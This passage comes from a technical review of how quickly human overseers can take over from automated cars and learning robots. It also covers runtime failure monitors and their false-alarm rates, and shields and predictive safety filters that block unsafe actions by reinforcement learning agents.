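In an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers given 3 seconds of warning took over after 1.14 seconds on average, and those given 7 seconds took over after 3.04. The four extra seconds of warning left only about two more seconds for the manoeuvre. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different experiments. A quick response also isn't necessarily safe, since several studies found that short warnings led to violent braking or steering.

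Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found recommended warning times of 5 to 15 seconds. They suggest setting the warning time to the predicted takeover time plus a buffer for the manoeuvre. In the experiments they compared, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the recommended buffer averaged 6 seconds. These add up to 8.65 seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second travels about 130 metres.

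Some of those recommendations aimed at comfort as well as safety, so the minimum needed for safety is probably lower. In one experiment that tested buffers of 3 to 6 seconds, 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the chosen limit. Drivers may ignore very early warnings because they mistake them for false alarms.

### From touching the controls to driving well

A driver can still be in danger after first touching the brake. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers of partially automated cars on real roads. They measured time to collision, the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing.

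The drivers were supposed to be watching the road while the automation was on. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. The median time until the danger eased was 2.1 seconds, and about a quarter of cases were unresolved after five seconds.

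Steering takes much longer to settle. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues had people drive on a simulated motorway with automation that sometimes switched off. On one drive it switched off every six minutes, and on another whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. In both cases, drivers made few steering corrections for about 10 seconds, then large ones, and needed 35 to 40 seconds to become steady. They steered better when the switch came at regular intervals and they could expect it.

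Nothing urgent happened in that first minute, so the result doesn't mean a driver needs 40 seconds to avoid an obstacle. The result matters more for training, because in HG-DAgger and PPL the agent learns from the person's actions throughout the takeover. If the system calls the person away from another task, the first actions it stores could be the worst ones. A developer could leave out the first few seconds or give them less weight, but those seconds may also contain a swerve that prevented a crash.

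### How far ahead a forecast has to reach

For a car that has to stop before a stationary obstacle, the minimum horizon is:

H = t + v / (2a)

Here t is the person's takeover time, v is the car's speed and a is its deceleration under braking. The second term is the time the car would take to cover its braking distance, v² / (2a), at its original speed. At 15 metres per second, with firm braking of 5 metres per second squared, this term is 1.5 seconds.

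A supervising driver with no other task would therefore need a forecast of about 3 seconds, and the driver with the phone in traffic would need about 4.8 seconds. Both figures assume average responses, so slower people would need a longer forecast. With a one-second forecast, even someone who reacted instantly would have to brake at 7.5 metres per second squared to stop in time. Steering round the obstacle can take less room than stopping, but it still leaves almost no time to react.

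PPL's overseers managed with one second of warning from the forecast because they had other warnings too. Someone watching the road sees a traffic cone long before the predicted path touches it, and the line on the screen shows whether the agent is steering away from it. The overseers were also holding the gamepad and expecting trouble. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, drivers responded one second faster to their second takeover than to their first, and half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. PPL's overseers had plenty of practice, since they were in control for 29% of the training steps.

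Preparation can't remove the delay entirely. In one experiment, drivers who only had to brake for an obvious red stop sign still took 0.87 seconds on average. Most of the time covered by PPL's forecast would have passed by then, so the overseer must get much of the warning from watching the road.

A person called from another task starts without that view. They have to look up, find the controls and work out what is happening, and they may not know there is a cone. The forecast, or the alarm based on it, is their only warning. For them, 4.8 seconds is close to the minimum, and Liang and colleagues' 8.65 seconds is a more realistic target.

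### What UN Regulation 157 requires

Car makers face the same problem when a car hands control back. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorway-type roads, at up to 130 km/h. The version that came into force in January 2023 sets out the following sequence:

1. The car asks the driver to take over. If it knows of the reason in advance, such as a motorway exit, it has to ask early enough to stop by itself before that point. If the reason is unexpected, such as missing lane markings, it has to ask as soon as it detects the problem.
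2. The car keeps driving while it waits, and makes the warning stronger after 4 seconds at the latest.
3. If the driver doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a stop. It may begin no sooner than 10 seconds after the request, unless there is a severe failure. It should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

At a steady 15 metres per second, the car covers 150 metres in the 10 seconds and another 28 while stopping. At 130 km/h the total is about 520 metres, so a request has to come at least that far before a planned exit.

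Under the rule, the car itself has to brake or swerve if a collision is imminent, even while it is signaling the driver to take over. The rule doesn't guarantee the driver 10 seconds of warning before an unexpected obstacle. A slow response from the driver is tolerable because the car can drive safely on its own for a while. A learning agent early in training hasn't yet learned to drive safely, so its developer has to provide a separate fallback or keep a person watching.

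Amendments to the regulation, due for a vote in March 2027, deal with approval procedures and safety management, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). The United Nations (2026) has also circulated a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general. The draft will pass unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months.

### Attention and over-trust

Regulation 157 also requires the car to check that the driver is available. The car must detect at least two signs, such as blinking, a head movement or use of the controls, within the previous 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it prompts the driver to take over. These checks can detect a driver who has fallen asleep, but they may miss one who is absorbed in a film and still blinking.

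In a stricter check, Merat and colleagues switched off the automation when drivers looked away. By the third time this happened, about half the drivers had learned to keep their eyes on the road. Those who lost the automation took 15 to 20 seconds to refocus on the road ahead, and their gaze kept wandering afterwards. Switching off the automation is therefore a risky way to regain a distracted driver's attention. A robot or simulator can instead pause until the overseer looks back at the screen, which is safer.

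Earlier experiments at the same laboratory found that as the automation did more, drivers looked at the road less and spent more time on other activities, such as watching a DVD. They paid more attention in heavy traffic, but drove worse when an incident ahead forced them to take over and change lanes. A person overseeing an agent is in a similar situation once the agent rarely makes mistakes.

Most takeover experiments show little about how hours of watching affect drivers. Zhang and colleagues left the length of automated driving out of their analysis because studies often didn't report it. In a Dutch simulator experiment, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the request to take over came only 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. Liang and colleagues point out that long, monotonous monitoring can tire drivers without making them sleepy.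 Average takeover times from short experiments therefore probably underestimate the time needed by someone near the end of a shift.

Trusting a forecast too much is a separate danger, even for an alert person. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 critical cases in which a car was rapidly approaching the one ahead. In 97 cases, the car ahead was visible on video but was missing from the recorded sensor data, appeared there late, or didn't match it. The recordings don't show whether the car's own automation made the same error. But a forecast calculated from that data could have shown a clear road, and a driver who believed the display instead of the view through the windscreen would have waited too long.

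### Does showing the machine's plan help?

There is little direct evidence that showing people a machine's planned path improves their takeovers. The closest results in Zhang and colleagues' analysis are for warnings that point towards the hazard and lights that show the state of the automation, neither of which made much difference to takeover time. Both cues may still help drivers choose a better manoeuvre, which takeover time doesn't measure.

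Sound and vibration had a much larger effect. Drivers responded 1.4 seconds faster to either than to a purely visual warning, although five or fewer studies compared them. PPL's red dots are purely visual, so a beep when they turn red might help an overseer who has glanced away more than a longer line would.

The robot and software experiments don't settle the question either. Jiang and colleagues changed both the display and the timing of the corrections, and Hossain and colleagues' result was too uncertain.

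Wang and Zhou's findings may help in deciding what a display should show. They fitted a model to how drivers braked after taking over, then used it to simulate one second of human driving from the automated car's position. They compared the simulation with what the car did, using a measure called looming, which is the closing speed divided by the gap. The odds that the driver would take over in the next quarter-second rose by about 20% for every 0.01 per second by which the car's looming exceeded the model's.

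This suggests that people tend to step in when a machine brakes later than they would. A display could therefore mark when a typical driver would already be slowing down, which is before a one-second forecast shows a collision. However, the measure improved takeover predictions only slightly (from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), so it would be a weak trigger by itself.

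### From drivers to robots and software

Some of these timings seem to carry over to robots. The Sirius operator's delay of about two seconds is close to the 2.14-second average for supervising drivers. But the robot arm in the cup example moves at 15 centimetres per second, so in 2.14 seconds it travels 32 centimetres instead of the car's 32 metres. A slow arm can also stop almost at once, which removes most of the braking time from the formula.

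The Sirius monitor gives at most 2.8 seconds of warning before a watching operator would have acted. That matches the average takeover time for drivers with no duty to watch, but those drivers were already at the controls, and an operator across the room would need longer. The simplest solution is for the robot to pause when it calls for help, if it can do so without dropping or spilling anything. A car in fast traffic can't safely stop suddenly, so driving needs the longer forecast more than most robot tasks do.

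For software agents, response time hardly matters if the program holds the action until the user answers. The useful forecast horizon then depends on how many steps pass before the harm appears, even if those steps take an hour. Response time matters more when the agent can't wait, for instance when it is trading shares or repairing a server that customers are using.

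## Runtime monitors: alarms with and without a forecast

A person called away from another task knows little about the situation beyond the alarm itself, so the alarm has to come early and usually be right. A program can raise an alarm without forecasting, by checking whether the present situation looks unfamiliar or whether the robot has stopped making progress. Forecasting is worth the added complexity only if it gives earlier or more accurate alarms than these simpler checks.

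### Alarms that look only at the present

The simplest check uses several copies of the policy. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, trained five or ten networks on the same demonstrations. The copies agree in states like those in the data and tend to diverge elsewhere, where no example constrains them. The learner acts only if both of these hold:

variance of the copies' actions ≤ χ

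(average action − expert's action)² ≤ τ

The learner acts only when it meets a variance condition and its action is close to the expert's. Otherwise the expert acts. The expert also labels every state visited, and the learner retrains after each run. Checking the second condition requires the expert's action, so it saves a person little work, and it was also the weaker of the two. In a pendulum-balancing task, it let the learner act in scattered and often dangerous states where the learner matched the expert by chance. The variance condition kept the learner near familiar states.

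The variance condition treats unfamiliar states as dangerous and familiar ones as safe. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption does not hold at bottlenecks, where even an expert has to come close to failure. For example, a robot threading a ring over a peg may miss even if it has seen the peg hundreds of times.

ThriftyDAgger's second trigger, a low estimated chance of success, is meant for such cases. If Q is that estimate, with later success counting for less, Hoque and colleagues have the robot call a person when:

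novelty > δ or 1 − Q > β

The program again measures novelty by how much the copies disagree. The developer chooses a budget of human help, and the program sets both thresholds to match. For a budget of 1% of steps, each threshold is the 99th percentile of scores in the states the robot has visited. In a simulated peg task, novelty triggered a call on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%, so the total was nearly twice the budget. After retraining on the person's corrections, the robot succeeded alone in 73 of 100 runs. It succeeded in 49 when either trigger was removed from training, and in 57 when people decided when to step in.

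A percentile threshold ranks states without establishing that any of them is dangerous. It flags the worst 1% of states whether the robot is clumsy or skilled, so the budget is better at limiting demands on the person's time than at protecting the robot.

Disagreement is also a poor guide when a task has several good solutions. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a competent policy may propose both. FIPER, a monitor by Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore measures the entropy of many plans sampled from the same policy. Entropy is low when the plans fall into a few clear groups, and high when they are scattered. A separate network measures how unfamiliar the camera images are. FIPER adds up each score over a recent window and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their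 thresholds:

unfamiliarity > γ_O and entropy > γ_A

Across five tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair, FIPER caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful runs. The average alarm came 30% of the way to the time limit. When either score alone could raise the alarm, FIPER caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs. The experiments end with the alarm, so nobody corrects the robot and the policy doesn't learn from the run.

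### When progress stalls

Unfamiliar images and uncertain plans are indirect signs of trouble. A robot can also fail confidently, for example by repeatedly closing its gripper beside the object. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) measures progress directly with Robometer-4B, a general-purpose model that uses the video and the instruction to score how much of the task is done, from 0 to 1.

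The trigger uses rank correlation, which is +1 if the score rises at every step, −1 if it falls at every step, and near 0 if it has no trend. The robot calls a person if either of these holds:

- Over the last 75 scores, the correlation is below −0.9 and the score is at least 0.05 below its peak. This detects sudden setbacks, such as a dropped object.
- Over the last 225 scores, the correlation is below 0. This detects a stall.

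At its most accurate settings, this trigger's balanced accuracy (the measure used earlier for ReAP) was at least 96% on each of four simulated tasks. With a single setting chosen on other tasks, the average alarm in failed runs came 35% of the way to the time limit on one new task and 41% on another.

When the alarm went off, a person took over the real robot arm by remote control until the end of the attempt, and the policy then trained on the corrections. After two rounds of this, average success on four tasks rose from 49% to 64%. Success reached 53% with ThriftyDAgger's trigger and the same amount of correction data, and 55% with a trigger based on the policy's uncertainty. Each policy had only 20 test runs per task, so one run changes a task's result by five percentage points.

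Li and colleagues describe the system as reactive. A robot may fail to grasp an object for several seconds before the system counts this as a stall. That delay is tolerable when the robot is handling a block, but not when it is handling a full glass. They suggest adding a world model so that the robot can ask for help before it carries out a bad action.

### ReAP: the same monitor with and without its forecast

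ReAP, the monitor whose real-robot alarms nobody acted on, makes such a prediction and allows a direct comparison. Its detector compresses the current camera images into a list of numbers and converts those numbers into a risk score. Liu and colleagues trained it without marking when each failure began. The target score is 0 throughout a successful run and rises evenly from 0 to 1 over a failed one.

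A second network receives the same numbers and the robot's next planned actions. It predicts the numbers the detector would produce after those actions, and the detector's scoring network then estimates the risk from them. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk exceeds its threshold.

The table compares the parts on four combinations of robot policy and simulated tasks. Alarm times are percentages of the run's length, averaged over failed runs.

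| Policy and tasks | Accuracy: current state | Accuracy: forecast | Accuracy: both | Alarm time: current state | Alarm time: forecast | Alarm time: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 74.4% | 76.4% | 77.0% | 45.0% | 40.6% | 32.6% |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 83.8% | 83.1% | 86.5% | 46.6% | 46.1% | 39.5% |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 79.5% | 79.2% | 78.5% | 35.6% | 34.2% | 30.6% |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 75.2% | 76.1% | 77.9% | 67.5% | 64.2% | 59.2% |

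The forecast alone brought the average alarm forward by 0.5% to 4.4% of the run. Combining it with the present-state detector brought the alarm forward by 5% to 12%, but much of that gain may not come from forecasting. Liu and colleagues count a missed failure as an alarm at 100% of the run, so catching more failures lowers the average alarm time even if no other alarm comes sooner. Any two imperfect alarms will also warn earlier when either can go off alone. A fairer test would compare the combination with a pair of present-state detectors at the same rate of false alarms.

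The length of the forecast is another reason for doubt, because OpenVLA plans one action at a time and so forecasts only a single step. Failed runs last 535 steps, so the 4.4% gain is about 24 steps, far more than a one-step forecast covers. The proposed action itself is probably informative. In one failed grasp, the gripper rotated much too far, and only the predictor raised an alarm. With the π0 policy, Liu and colleagues varied the horizon from 1 to 30 steps, and the average alarm time stayed between 46.1% and 47.9%, with the latest alarms at the two longest horizons.

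They also tested whether the predictor needs the actions. With OpenVLA, its accuracy fell from 76% to 60% when they retrained it with every action set to zero, and to 67% when they gave the trained predictor actions from a different run, so it clearly uses the plan. But the detector, which never sees an action, scored 74%. The test therefore shows that a forecast without the plan is bad, but not that a forecast with the plan is much better than no forecast.

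The predictor and the detector each catch some failures that the other misses. At one threshold setting, 17 of OpenVLA's 75 failures were caught only by the predictor and 4 only by the detector. For π0, 4 of 60 were caught only by the predictor and 9 only by the detector. A forecast may therefore be most useful for policies that tend to choose visibly odd actions.

On the real robot, the complete monitor was barely more accurate than the best alarms that make no forecast. It led by two or three points for folding cloth and by less than one point for stacking plates, and it tied with FIPER for picking up cubes. With so few test runs, these gaps are too small to mean much. ReAP's cube alarms did come earlier overall, on a combined measure of accuracy and timing.

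### Reading failure from a world model

*FARM* (Pei, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also looks for signs of failure in a predictive model, but trains no new predictor. It freezes a world model already trained for robot control, then trains a very small network, with 33,985 parameters, to convert the model's internal state into a failure score. The run's risk is the highest score so far.

Pei and colleagues measure FARM by the chance that it scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50%. FARM reached 86% on seven simulated tasks, and about 75% after the first quarter of each run. To see where the signal came from, they trained the same small network on different stages of the world model's calculation. Nearly all the information about failure was present before the model had predicted anything, since the network scored 83.1% on the input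 to the prediction stage, 82.4% at the halfway point and 85.7% on the final predicted state.

On three tasks left out of training, FARM scored 66%. A much simpler alarm, which checks whether each new plan agrees with the previous one where they overlap, scored 68% with no training on failures. FARM's score rose to 76% after training on 35 labelled runs of each new task.

FARM's real-robot results provide little evidence about early warning. In three of the four setups, Pei and colleagues scored only the end of the recording, when a failure may already be obvious. In the fourth, a Franka arm performing 13 tasks, they scored the whole run. FARM reached 52% there without retraining, which is close to chance, and 76% after they retrained the small network. No person responded to its scores, and the robot's policy did not learn from them.

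Forecasting works better on longer tasks. *Foresight*, a detector that runs the policy's planned actions through a world model, reached 78% balanced accuracy on four simulated household tasks averaging 8,557 steps, compared with 64% for the best alternative. Its developers chose predicted features after comparing them with features of the current images. But Foresight also keeps a memory of the whole run. On real robot arms, a version that scored each forecast separately did little better than guessing, while versions with memory usually did well. In a task with many stages, knowing what the robot has already done may matter as much as predicting what it will do next.

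### Why most alarms are false when failures are rare

Even an accurate monitor can be a nuisance in ordinary use. Suppose a program checks a robot in short windows, of which 1 in 1,000 leads to failure. The monitor catches 95% of those windows and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. In 100,000 windows:

- 100 lead to failure, and the monitor flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are safe, and the monitor flags 4,995 of them.

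Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms (1.9%) are correct. If each window lasts one second, the person gets an alarm about every 20 seconds. In a system that learns from takeovers, most of the stored corrections would come from moments when nothing was wrong.

The general formula, where p is the share of windows that lead to failure, is:

share of alarms that are right = p × catch rate / (p × catch rate + (1 − p) × false-flag rate)

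Catching every failure would raise the share of alarms that are right to only 2.0%. Cutting false flags from 5% to 1% of safe windows would raise it to 8.7%. For half the alarms to be right, the monitor would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 safe windows. A forecast that finds a few more failures therefore helps the person less than one that prevents false alarms.

This monitor has a balanced accuracy of 95%, higher than ReAP achieved on any task. Balanced accuracy gives failed and successful runs equal weight no matter how rare failures are, and test sets contain far more failures than a useful robot would produce. In the OpenVLA test, half of the 150 runs failed. ReAP flagged 62 of the failures and 21 of the successes, so 75% of its alarms were right. If only 1% of runs failed and ReAP still flagged the same shares of failures and successes, 3% of its alarms would be right. In the π0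 test, ReAP flagged 51 of 60 failures and only 3 of 90 successes, so about 20% of its alarms would be right if 1% of runs failed.

False alarms also accumulate over a run, as they do over the steps of MBHI's imagined rollouts. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of safe windows and its errors are independent, it would interrupt 99% of safe 100-window runs at least once. Errors in neighbouring windows usually occur together, so the real figure would be lower. FIPER reduces the problem by keeping running totals, and the Sirius monitor does so by waiting for several flags.

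### What calibration on successful runs can promise

Examples of failure would help developers set thresholds, but failures are dangerous to collect and too varied to list. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show six ways a single policy failed to put a square on a peg, including dropping it early, dropping it late and leaving it tilted. They calibrate on successful runs alone, using a method called conformal prediction.

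For example, a developer could record 19 successful runs, note the highest risk score in each, and set the threshold at the highest of those 19 scores. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its peak score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold and causes a false alarm is 1 in 20. More runs allow the developer to guarantee a lower false-alarm rate. With ten runs, the number FIPER used for each of its real tasks, this method can't guarantee a rate below 1 in 11.

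That guarantee covers only successful runs. It doesn't limit missed failures, since a monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it. It also doesn't determine what share of alarms will be right, because that depends on how often the robot fails.

Whether the guarantee applies also depends on how the developer sets the threshold. FIPER got its best results with a separate threshold for each moment of the run, which the guarantee does not cover. This version gives a successful run many chances to trigger a false alarm, and it flagged 35% of successes. Two kinds of threshold that the guarantee does cover flagged 13% and 16% of successes, but caught only 59% and 72% of failures. Even those false-alarm rates were above the 1% to 10% that Römer and colleagues aimed for, probably because some successful test runs involved altered objects or positions, which fall outside the guarantee.

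Combining monitors also changes the false-alarm rate. If two monitors each flag at most 15% of successful runs and either can raise the alarm, together they may flag up to 30%. Each part of ReAP had a 15% target, and the whole system flagged 28% of OpenVLA's successful runs. FIPER avoids this increase by raising an alarm only when both of its scores are high.

Retraining the policy can also make a calibration out of date, just as it does with tests of the Sirius alarms. In simulation, Li and colleagues recalibrated or retrained three competing monitors on 50 new runs after every round of policy training. They left these monitors out of the real-robot tests because calibration on 20 runs was too unstable. Reward-DAgger's trigger depends on progress in the video rather than on the policy, so they kept its settings fixed throughout. They had tuned those settings on both failed and successful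 runs from four simulated tasks. Tuning on only one task often made the trigger less accurate on others.

### Has forecasting beaten a well-tuned present-state alarm?

For short tasks with a robot arm, the evidence so far suggests that forecasting adds little. ReAP's two parts were about equally accurate in simulation, and most of FARM's signal was present before any prediction. ReAP's combined alarm came earlier in all four simulated tests, but without a matched pair of present-state alarms for comparison, it is unclear how much of the extra warning time comes from the forecast. The strongest evidence for forecasting comes from long household tasks, where Foresight had a 14-point lead, although memory may explain part of it.

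The present-state alarms in these comparisons may also have been weaker than they could have been. Liu and colleagues tested an alarm that triggered when the score from Robometer, the progress model behind Reward-DAgger, fell below a limit that changed during the run. It reached 74% with OpenVLA and 83% with π0, almost the same as ReAP's detector. Reward-DAgger looks for drops and stalls in Robometer's scores, and its 96% came from tasks in the same LIBERO-10 set. The policies and tuning differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But both monitors can run on recorded video, so testing them on the same runs would take little effort.

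Such a test should also use a better measure than the percentage of the run that has passed, such as whether the task is still recoverable when the alarm goes off, which a person judged in the real-robot trials of Reward-DAgger. An alarm 40% of the way through is early enough if the robot is fumbling with a towel, but too late if it has just let go of a glass. A present-state alarm has almost nothing to detect before a sudden failure like letting go of the glass, so a forecast can help most with these failures, and a test set would need many of them to show that benefit.

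## Shields: blocking unsafe actions without a person

An alarm is useful only if someone is free to act on it. A shield works without a person, checking each action the agent proposes and replacing any that would break a safety rule. MBHI also replaces dangerous actions automatically, but its blockers had to learn from people's labels which actions are dangerous. In the original version of shielding, an engineer writes the safety rule and a model of the environment, and a program works out beforehand which actions are safe in each situation.

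### From a written rule to a set of safe states

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build a shield as follows:

1. An engineer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "the tank must never overflow".
2. The engineer also writes an abstraction, which is a simplified model of the environment. It can leave out most details but must allow for everything the real environment might do.
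3. A program treats the two as a game in which the agent picks actions and the environment picks the worst outcome the model permits. The program finds every state from which the agent can keep to the rule forever. This set is the winning region.
4. While the agent runs, the shield allows an action only if every outcome in the model stays inside the winning region.

One example is a tank with a capacity of 100 litres. An open valve adds up to 2 litres per second, and once open it has to stay open for three seconds. The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres, because 6 more litres could flow in before the valve can close again. The program computed this shield in less than a second.

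Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent with such a shield never breaks the rule, however little it has learned, as long as the environment fits the model. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, because it blocks only actions that could lead to an unavoidable violation in some environment that fits the model.

In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. It never crashed with a shield, while an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, a shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and the agent scored about as well as it did without the shield. That shield read the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator, whereas a robot would have to estimate such quantities from its sensors.

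### A car that must be able to stop

An invented example shows why the winning region matters. A car moves along a line of cells towards an obstacle. At each step the agent raises the speed by 1, lowers it by 1 or keeps it, and the car then moves a number of cells equal to its new speed. If the agent brakes at every step from speed v, the car travels (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 cells before it stops, so it can stop in time only if the obstacle is more than that many cells away.

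Suppose the speed is 3 and the obstacle is 9 cells away.

| Action | New speed | Distance to obstacle after the move | Cells covered while stopping | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 2 | 7 | 1 | Allows |
| Keep speed | 3 | 6 | 3 | Allows |
| Speed up | 4 | 5 | 6 | Blocks |

Once the car speeds up, it hits the obstacle even if it brakes fully, because it moves 3 cells and then 2. A one-step forecast shows only that the obstacle is still 5 cells away, so it gives no reason to step in.

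A three-step forecast that repeats the current action, as PPL's does, makes the opposite mistake. At a constant speed of 3, the car covers 9 cells and hits the obstacle, so the forecast would show a collision even though the agent can still brake in time one step later. The winning region avoids both errors because it depends on whether the agent can still escape, not on what the agent would do next.

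To find the region, the program starts with every state in which the car has not crashed. It removes the states from which every action causes a crash, then the states from which every action leads to a crash or a removed state, and repeats this last step until it finds no more states to remove. It removes the state with speed 4 and the obstacle 5 cells away in the second round. Thomas and colleagues call the removed states irrecoverable.

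### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A preemptive shield limits the agent's options before it chooses. In the example, it would offer only "slow down" and "keep speed". A post-posed shield waits for the agent's choice and changes that choice only if it is unsafe. This works even with a finished policy that was never designed for a shield. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

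If none of the ranked actions is safe, Alshiekh and colleagues let the shield substitute any safe action, which may suit the task poorly. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) instead simulates the safe options a few steps ahead and uses the results to guide the choice. In its grid worlds, even a short forecast could be enough to find the best path.

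### When the written model is wrong

The proof doesn't cover conditions that the model leaves out. Suppose the road is icy and the brakes grip only on every second step. From speed 3, the car may then cover 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 9 cells before it stops, so if the obstacle is 9 cells away, it may already be too late to avoid a collision. A shield built for a dry road would still treat two actions as safe.

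Alshiekh and colleagues count a departure from the model as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work where the model holds. In their water-tank game, after one reading that contradicts the model, the shield allows every action. An engineer using this design would want a separate alarm for that case.

Having to write the model is also the method's main drawback. The toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model automatically from a grid world's program, then computes the shield once before training. This approach doesn't work for a kitchen, which has no program to generate a model from.

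Other researchers try to build shields without a complete model. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of each outcome while the agent explores, and compute the shield from those estimates. The shield may be too cautious at first, but it adapts as the estimates improve.

Probabilistic logic shields need no complete model either, but they typically look only one or a few steps ahead, so a one-step version could let the car speed up. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) add a learned estimate of the chance that a whole manoeuvre will end safely. In a simulated city, this made training considerably safer without hurting performance.

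### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter doesn't compute the safe states in advance. At every step it looks for one escape plan, a sequence of actions u₀, u₁, … that solves this problem:

minimise (distance between the agent's action a and u₀)², provided that

- every predicted state obeys the safety limits, and
- the plan ends in a state from which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

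If the agent's own action can start such a plan, the filter allows it. Otherwise, the filter carries out the nearest action that can. For the car on the line, a suitable end state is to be stopped before the obstacle. No plan that begins by speeding up can stop the car in time, so the filter would keep the speed at 3.

The predictions usually come from equations that engineers wrote or from statistical models that scale poorly to large datasets. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) uses several neural networks instead. For each plan, its filter, UPSi, calculates a region meant to contain every state the system could reach, and the whole region has to stay within the limits. The plan also has to stay among states where the networks' predictions agree closely. Otherwise, the filter could choose a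 plan that appears safe only because the predictions are wrong.

In simulations of a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole, and a drone, agents using a simplified version broke the safety limits less often during training than agents using an earlier filter based on neural networks. The difference was clearest on the cart and the drone. The agents earned about as much reward as they did without a filter. The calculation is still too slow for real-time use.

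### Latent safety filters

Some failures are hard to express as limits on position or speed. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted a robot arm to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. They trained a world model on 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of spills. People labelled the images in which sweets had visibly fallen out, and a classifier learned to recognise these images.

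The filter then has to find the moment at which a spill becomes unavoidable, which comes before anything falls. It learns a safety value V for each latent state z:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′)}

Here ℓ(z) is the classifier's score, which is negative if the failure is already visible, and z′ is the state the world model predicts after an action. V is negative if the robot has failed or will fail whatever it does. Like the shield's program, the formula works backwards from failures to the states that lead to them, but it does so gradually instead of in rounds. If the agent's action would bring V below a threshold, a learned safety policy takes over.

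In a simulated task, the robot had to pick up a block between two others without knocking them over. On one recording, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they had fallen. Across 50 runs, the filter reduced the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20%.

On the real arm, a policy trained on bad lifts spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, only a single Skittle spilled. The filter did not change the performance of a well-trained policy.

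It also prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours, but failed with two kinds of M&M's. The M&M's bags are stiffer, and Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the world model recognised them as bags of sweets but predicted their movement wrongly, just as the car's model had the wrong physics for the icy road.

### Which guarantees survive

A shield with a correct written model can guarantee that the agent will never break the rule. If the model is learned instead, the guarantee is conditional or statistical.

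UPSi has a strong theoretical safety guarantee. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the predicted region contains every state the system could reach, provided that wherever the networks agree, their average prediction is correct and they don't underestimate random noise. Training also has to start with a controller that is already safe. The version they tested calculates uncertainty more crudely and sometimes relaxes the limits, so the proof doesn't cover it.

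The shield in *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) needs no model of the environment. The paper proves a limit on the average harm during training, but the limit depends on the accuracy of a learned estimate of future harm. Cao and Bansal use a filter that becomes more cautious after bad predictions, and they prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the margin the filter allows for. The robot can still fail while the error is within that margin, for example if the safety value itself is wrong.

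Nakamura and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for their filter, because the world model, the classifier and the safety value may all contain errors. Calibration can add a statistical guarantee to such a filter. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) calibrate the threshold on recorded unsafe actions instead of the successful runs that the runtime monitors used, so the guarantee limits missed dangers rather than false alarms. Somebody must first collect the unsafe examples, but with 99 of them a developer can keep the chance of a new unsafe action getting past the filter to at most 1%.

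The 1% applies to each unsafe proposal, so the total risk grows as the agent makes more of them. As with the monitors, the calibration can go out of date if the agent is still learning, because its mistakes change.

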